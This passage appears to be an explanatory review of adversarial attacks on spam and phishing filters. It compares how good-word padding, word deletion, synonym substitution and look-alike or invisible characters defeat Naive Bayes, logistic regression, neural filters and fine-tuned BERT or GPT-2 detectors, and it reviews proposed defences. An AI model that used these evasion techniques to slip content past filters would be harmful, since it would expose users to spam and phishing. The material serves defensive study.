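The prediction is robust exactly when the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other. Suppose there are 100 spam and 100 ham messages, and a new message contains "prize" and "free". Among the spam, 50 messages are known to contain "prize" and 40 to contain "free". Among the ham, the figures are 10 and 20, and the entry for each word is missing in another 10 messages. The lowest possible score for spam is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 and the highest for ham is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the prediction of spam is robust. If 30 entries were missing for each word in the ham, the highest possible score for ham would also be 0.10, and the prediction would no longer be robust. The check takes about as long as training the classifier.

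The same separation of counts helps an attacker. Bian and colleagues also asked how few entries someone must alter to overturn a prediction. For a single message, a simple procedure finds the minimum quickly by either repeatedly raising the smallest count in the losing class or repeatedly lowering the smallest count in the winning class. Combining the two never takes fewer changes. If the example above has no missing entries, overturning the prediction by raising the ham counts takes 60 changes, but removing "free" from 37 of the 40 spam messages that contain it is enough.

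The problem becomes much harder when the attacker wants to overturn several predictions at once, because one altered entry can affect all of them. Bian and colleagues prove that finding the minimum number of altered entries in this case is NP-complete for data with three or more features, which means no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

This gives a mailbox little protection, since an attack can work without being the one that takes the least effort. The guarantee for single verdicts doesn't carry over directly either. It covers changes to entries in a table of fixed size, and the researchers tested their methods on data about subjects such as heart disease, wine and mushrooms. Someone who poisons a spam filter by e-mail adds new messages and can't change the old ones, so a guarantee for that case would need limits on the number of messages added and the number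 of words in each.

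## Do filters without the independence assumption hold up better?

Most of the attacks described so far use words whose effect on the score an attacker can predict. The independence assumption seems to make this prediction possible, because it turns the score into a sum where each word has the same effect whatever else the message contains. An attacker can therefore learn a word's effect once and keep reusing the word.

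The main objection is that logistic regression also adds up fixed weights, although it doesn't assume independence. It assumes only that the log odds are a weighted sum. Independence guarantees this, but it can also be true when words are dependent. For example, if "prize" and "winner" always occur together, the log odds can still be a sum that counts the pair once. The attacker's main method therefore still works without the independence assumption. In the Hotmail experiment, a spammer who could test words even found the maximum entropy filter easier to defeat than Naive Bayes.

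### How joint fitting concentrates weight

Instead of setting each weight from one word's counts, logistic regression looks for the set of weights that makes the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. A common version minimises

sum over messages of −ln P(correct label) + c × sum over words of weight²

The penalty is a form of regularisation, and the constant c sets its strength.

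Suppose "meeting" and "agenda" always occur together and the pair justifies a weight of −1.61. Naive Bayes gives −1.61 to each word, or −3.22 in total. In logistic regression, any two weights that add up to −1.61 fit the training mail equally well, so the choice depends on the penalty. The squared penalty favours sharing the weight equally, which gives a sum of squares of 1.30, over putting it all on "meeting", which gives 2.59. Another common penalty, the lasso, uses the absolute sizes of the weights, which add up to 1.61 either way. If "meeting" predicts ham slightly better than "agenda", the lasso tends to give "meeting" all the weight.

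Sharing weight among words makes a spammer's work harder. If ten words that always occur together share the −1.61, each has a weight of −0.16, and the spammer must add all ten to get the effect of one word with the full weight. Increasing c encourages sharing even when some words fit slightly better than others, but it also shrinks useful weights. This is consistent with Lowd and Meek's finding that the spammer needed more words when they strengthened the penalty on their maximum entropy filter.

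Double counting can accidentally protect a filter, and joint fitting removes that protection. Suppose a spam message contains four words that always occur together and are six times as common in spam as in ham. Naive Bayes counts that ratio four times and puts the odds for spam at 1,296, while a well-fitted logistic regression counts it once and puts them at 6. The spammer then adds unrelated words that are each seven times as common in ham as in spam. The odds fall below 1, and the message passes, after one added word with logistic regression but only after four with Naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek measured weights relative to the margin of the median blocked message, so their results would not distinguish smaller margins from larger weights.

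### Four properties that attackers use

Four properties help an attacker: an additive score, weights of both signs, unlimited repetition, and weights that outsiders can guess from public text. They depend on the independence assumption to different degrees.

Additive scores follow from independence, but logistic regression and linear support vector machines have them too.

Good words can cancel bad ones because some words have positive weights and others have negative weights, which has little to do with the independence assumption. In the multinomial model, the probabilities of all words add up to one in each class, so if one word is more common in spam than in ham, another must be more common in ham, whether or not the words are related. Any filter that uses words as evidence of ham will have negative weights, however it learns them.

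Repeating a word can shift a filter's score without limit because the filter treats each copy as an independent draw. Capping or ignoring extra copies removes this effect, but the filter still assumes that different words are independent.

Of the weaknesses of Naive Bayes, guessable weights are the most closely tied to the independence assumption. A spammer can approximate the weights from public word frequencies, as Lowd and Meek did with Reuters news. In a jointly fitted filter, a word's weight also depends on the other words in the training mail, so public frequencies are a poorer guide. But a spammer who can send test messages doesn't need to guess the weights of either filter.

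### The same padding against three kinds of filter

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) tested the assumption directly by running Naive Bayes and jointly fitted filters under the same attack. They sorted 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 corpus by date into eleven sets, trained the filters on one set and tested them on the next. All the filters used the same 500 words.

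The simulated spammer padded half of the spam messages with up to 500 words each, drawn from the 1,000 words with the highest ratio of ham frequency to spam frequency. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 words that the filters used. The researchers set each threshold so that 90% of blocked messages were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught without padding | Spam caught with 500 added words |
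|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |

Since half of the spam had no padding, a filter that caught 50% of spam was missing nearly every padded message. Naive Bayes also failed with less padding than logistic regression did. Without padding, naive Bayes scored a random spam message above a random ham message 97.6% of the time. With 50 added words, this fell to 81.6%, while the figure for logistic regression fell only from 98.1% to 92.8%.

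Lowd and Meek found the opposite ranking when the spammer could send test messages. The choice of words probably explains the difference. Jorgensen and colleagues chose words by a ratio of word frequencies, which is almost exactly how Naive Bayes sets its weights, so their list suited an attack on Naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek's searches found the best words for each filter separately. When the simulated spammer knew the 500 words and added all the good ones to every spam message, each of the three filters caught less than 6% of the spam.

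Attacks also weakened both kinds of filter in other comparisons. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment on about a million messages, in which Webb and colleagues hid spam among portions of legitimate mail. The accuracy of Naive Bayes, a support vector machine and two other filters fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* cites work by Gu and colleagues in which messages altered to fool Naive Bayes also disrupted logistic regression, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine.

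The independence assumption seems to have mattered more when the filters trained on padded spam. Jorgensen and colleagues added the full list of good words to every spam message in both the training and test mail. Every filter recovered except Naive Bayes, which caught about 64% of the spam. This may be because Naive Bayes adjusts the weight of each added word separately, while fitting the weights jointly can produce a combination that separates padded spam from ham. However, Lowd and Meek's Naive Bayes filter recovered well after retraining on a different kind of padding.

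### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues designed a filter that changes the additive score. It divides a message into parts, uses logistic regression to estimate the probability p that each part is spam, and combines the results as

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

One suspicious part is enough to block the message. Suppose the sales pitch has a spam probability of 95% and the padding 1%. The formula gives the whole message a probability of 95.05%. More padding could push the second part closer to zero, but the total would never fall below 95%. If the filter instead added the log odds of the two parts, the result would be only about 16%.

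The protection depends on the sales pitch and the padding falling in separate parts of the message. A version that cut each message in half caught 97.2% of the spam without padding but 67.3% with 500 words added at the end, because long padding spilled into both halves. When the spammer scattered good words through the message, placing three before and after every six original words, this version caught 50.6%.

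Sorting the words by type worked much better. The filter grouped words into those common in spam, those common in ham and neutral ones. It caught 96.3% of the spam without padding and 92.7% with 500 added words. With two other ways of dividing the message, both based on comparisons with average spam and ham, the detection rate fell to 60.7% and 56.5%.

Even the best version caught only 74.3% of the spam when the spammer knew the training mail and the chosen words, and only 77.2% of the mail it blocked was spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all their filters defeated for practical purposes in this test. The neutral and ham-like groups can also raise a message's spam probability, and good words can cancel that contribution. When the researchers discarded both groups, the attack had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of the spam.

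The thresholds in these experiments also favored the filters. If 10% of blocked mail is legitimate, few people would let the filter delete messages unread, and a threshold that blocked less legitimate mail would make the attacks even easier.

### Making Naive Bayes anticipate the attacker

A filter can also keep the word probabilities of Naive Bayes but respond to them differently. In an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game that penalises the spammer for each change to a message.

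With additive scores, the spammer has to lower the score by at least the margin while changing the message as little as possible. If the aim is to add the fewest words, the solution is to add the strongest ham words first. If the aim is to add the fewest letters, the choice becomes a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most value into limited space. Suppose the margin is 2.7, "conference" lowers the score by 2, and "memo" and "team" lower it by 1.4 each. "Memo" and "team" together are enough and take only eight letters, while "conference" takes ten and is not enough on its own. Large knapsack problems can be very hard to solve exactly, but rounding the weights makes a good solution quick to find.

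The adapted filter works backwards. For each message, it asks which spam messages the spammer would have changed into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P(altered message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into it

A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes. Altered spam therefore tends to pass narrowly, and deleting any one of the added words would get it blocked. The adapted filter gives ham words less weight in a message that passes this narrowly, so the effect of a word depends on the rest of the message.

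Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, which has 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words or up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing spam.

| Attack | Missed by Naive Bayes | Missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
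| Words added, equal cost | 481 | 93 |
| Words added, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Under the attacks that added words, the adapted filter did about as well as ordinary Naive Bayes did without an attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It still used independent word probabilities to model spam before the spammer altered it. This is strong evidence that the independence assumption alone doesn't make a good word attack succeed. The filter must also respond to each word in a fixed way and ignore the possibility that a spammer added it.

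The experiment gave the filter a large advantage by supplying it with the spammer's exact costs and method. The spammer knew the Naive Bayes model but didn't expect the filter to adapt. Naveiro and colleagues later used a similar idea with uncertain estimates of the spammer's behaviour, which are closer to the information a real filter could have.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns. In each round, the spammer trained a Naive Bayes model on the latest verdicts and attacked that model. The adapted filter did better than plain Naive Bayes throughout, but its results alternated between two levels. After the spammer used a good word, the new model treated it as evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped it. The word then became useful again, and the spammer returned to it.

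### A filter with no good words

The simplest way to stop ham words from cancelling spam words is to forbid negative weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained a logistic regression with this constraint. The filter blocks a message when the weights of its words add up to at least a threshold learned from the training mail. Ham words help to set this threshold during training, but their weights end up at zero, so adding them to a message doesn't change the total.

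They compared this filter with an ordinary logistic regression with the lasso. Both filters recorded which of the 10,000 most common words each message contained. The simulated spammer knew all the weights and added the strongest ham words to every spam message.

| Collection and filter | Accuracy without attack | Share of spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam | Added words that got all spam through |
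|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| TREC 2006, no negative weights | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | impossible |
| TREC 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| TREC 2007, no negative weights | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | impossible |

The two ordinary filters were almost perfect on unaltered mail from 2007, but an attack using four words got spam past them. Neither assumed independence, so this is the clearest evidence that the weakness remains without that assumption. The lasso probably made the attack easier by concentrating weight on a few words.

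The protection also caused the filter to block many legitimate messages. If the test mail had the same proportions of spam and ham as the full collections, the filter without negative weights blocked about 15% of legitimate messages in the 2006 test and 7% in the 2007 test. A colleague's message "prize meeting today" could be blocked because "prize" still counts towards spam, but "meeting" can no longer offset it.

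Fleshman and colleagues argue that losing some accuracy is reasonable when the alternative fails completely under attack. They suggest using the restricted filter only when there are signs of an attack. They say their filter outperformed Jorgensen and colleagues' best one, but the comparison is loose because the earlier filter used 500 words instead of 10,000 and always had to classify mail newer than its training mail.

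A spammer can still remove or disguise spam words, which the experiment did not allow. Fleshman and colleagues describe a less drastic defence by Kołcz and Teo, who kept the weights as even as possible so that an attacker would have to change many features. However, Grosse and colleagues found a similar method ineffective when they tested it on malicious software.

### Context without protection from padding

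All the filters up to this point discard word order. A filter based on text compression keeps it. Such a filter builds one compression model from spam and another from ham, then assigns a message to the class whose model compresses it better. It predicts each character from the ones just before it, so it doesn't treat neighbouring words as independent. Its score is nevertheless a sum:

ln P(message | class) = sum over characters of ln P(character | preceding characters, class)

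Jorgensen and colleagues tried their good word attack on a compression filter by Bratko and Filipič. The filter's model looks back only a short way, so a block of ham text at the end of a message adds nearly the same amount to the score whatever sales pitch precedes it. When the filter read up to 10,000 bytes of each message, padding half the spam with 500 words reduced the share of spam it caught to 62.7%. By default it read only 2,500 bytes, which cut off some of the padding and reduced the damage. Nearly all the mail it blocked was spam, so its threshold for blocking was much stricter than those of the other filters, and the catch rates are not directly comparable.

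In a neural network, the effect of a word can depend on much more of the message. *A Comprehensive Analysis* (2025) tested six neural networks on Enron-Spam, including an LSTM, which processes words in order and keeps a running memory, and a transformer, which relates every word to every other. DistilBERT, a small transformer, was trained on a large body of general text and then on e-mail.

The researchers chose words for some of the attacks by giving the LSTM one word at a time and recording how strongly it predicted spam. They then deleted the high-scoring words, replaced them with synonyms, or added a sentence of ham to each spam message. The table shows the share of spam that five of the filters missed, calculated from the published counts. It omits a convolutional network, whose figures for the added sentence appear to belong to a different attack.

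| Filter | No attack | Ham sentence added | Spam words deleted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2% | 2.8% | 71.9% | 7.0% |
| Dense network | 1.1% | 18.3% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| LSTM with attention | 1.0% | 8.4% | 40.4% | 4.9% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.3% |
| DistilBERT | 5.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% | 10.5% |

Adding one sentence of ham did limited damage to most of these filters. Deleting spam words did far more damage, even though the researchers had scored each word separately and on only one of the networks. A spammer can therefore still learn which words matter from one model and use them against another, although the effect of each word is no longer fixed. Deleting words may also ruin the advertisement, and the experiment did not check whether the altered messages would still sell anything. The number of errors on ham also changed, even in the test that was supposed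 to add ham sentences only to spam, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

The same researchers generated 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages with GPT-3.5. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, and the other five filters each classified fewer than half correctly. All six filters were trained on Enron mail, so the result reflects the change of source as well as the use of a language model.

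### Good words at the start of a message

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, attacked BERT and GPT-2, two language models they had fine-tuned to recognise spam. They found good words by attacking a support vector machine, then added them to spam at various positions. Enron mail yielded 11 words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". They also wrote a sentence containing all 11.

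| Position of the added text in Enron spam | Spam missed with separate words | Spam missed with a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27% to 38% | 38% to 53% |
| After the third sentence | 5% to 13% | 4% to 11% |
| At the end | 1.5% to 5.4% | 2.1% to 4.8% |

Without an attack, the models missed between 0.9% and 3.5%. Position would make no difference in a bag-of-words model. Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows.

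A simpler explanation is that their models took only the first 32 tokens of each message as input. The added sentence has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, which take up at least 34 tokens. When it came first, it left little or no room for the spam, and when it came at the end of a longer message, it was cut off. The 100% figure therefore shows the danger of a short input limit, but it is weak evidence of how BERT or GPT-2 would weigh good words against a sales pitch if both fit within the limit.

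Tang and Li also trained models on one collection and tested them on another. They call this a poisoning attack, although they did not alter the training data. After two rounds of training on Ling-Spam, GPT-2 missed 32% of the spam in Enron, compared with 3% in Ling-Spam. The models read words in context, but they still depended on the kind of mail they were trained on.

### What the 2026 tests add

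More recent tests suggest that short padding is a weak attack on some context-sensitive filters. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a DistilBERT spam filter generally still assigned high spam probabilities after mild word substitutions, changes in spacing or the addition of a short harmless phrase. *Evasion Attacks* limits this finding to one model, one data set and a small set of changes. The phrase was also much shorter than the padding that defeated older filters.

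*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) tests classical models and transformers that detect phishing text messages against the same three attacks: disguised characters, changes to message structure, and switches between languages. The first two nearly destroyed the performance of the classical models. The transformers held up substantially better, though structural changes harmed them most. The paper also finds some evidence that a transformer is easier to attack when it concentrates its attention on a few tokens. This would resemble the problem of concentrated weights in logistic regression, although attention is not a fixed weight.

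Disguised characters can still be a serious problem for language models. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three phone apps, three online services and several publicly available models in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They sent messages to the phones from a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's history would not affect the results. Every system missed more than 5% of the spam, and all were vulnerable to alterations such as invisible characters and letters replaced with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The researchers confirmed that these alterations remained in the messages after delivery to real phones.

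Salman and colleagues found that training their models on altered messages protected them well against similar changes, but left a substantial gap when the training had not included look-alike letters. Such letters change the tokens the filter receives, although a person still reads the same word. The researchers got better results by combining models that split text into tokens differently and treating a message as spam even if only a minority of the models flagged it, but this also increased false positives.

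Context-sensitive filters seem to remove part of the old weakness but add new ones. A good word no longer has one effect that a spammer can add up in advance, but the result may depend on where the text appears, how much of it the model reads and how the model splits words into tokens. Adding good words can also still work. It is hard to measure how much safer these filters are, because the attacks range from one added phrase to 500 words and the messages from long e-mails to short texts. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026), which compares logistic regression on words with DistilBERT, notes that few controlled tests have examined both kinds of detector under the same conditions.
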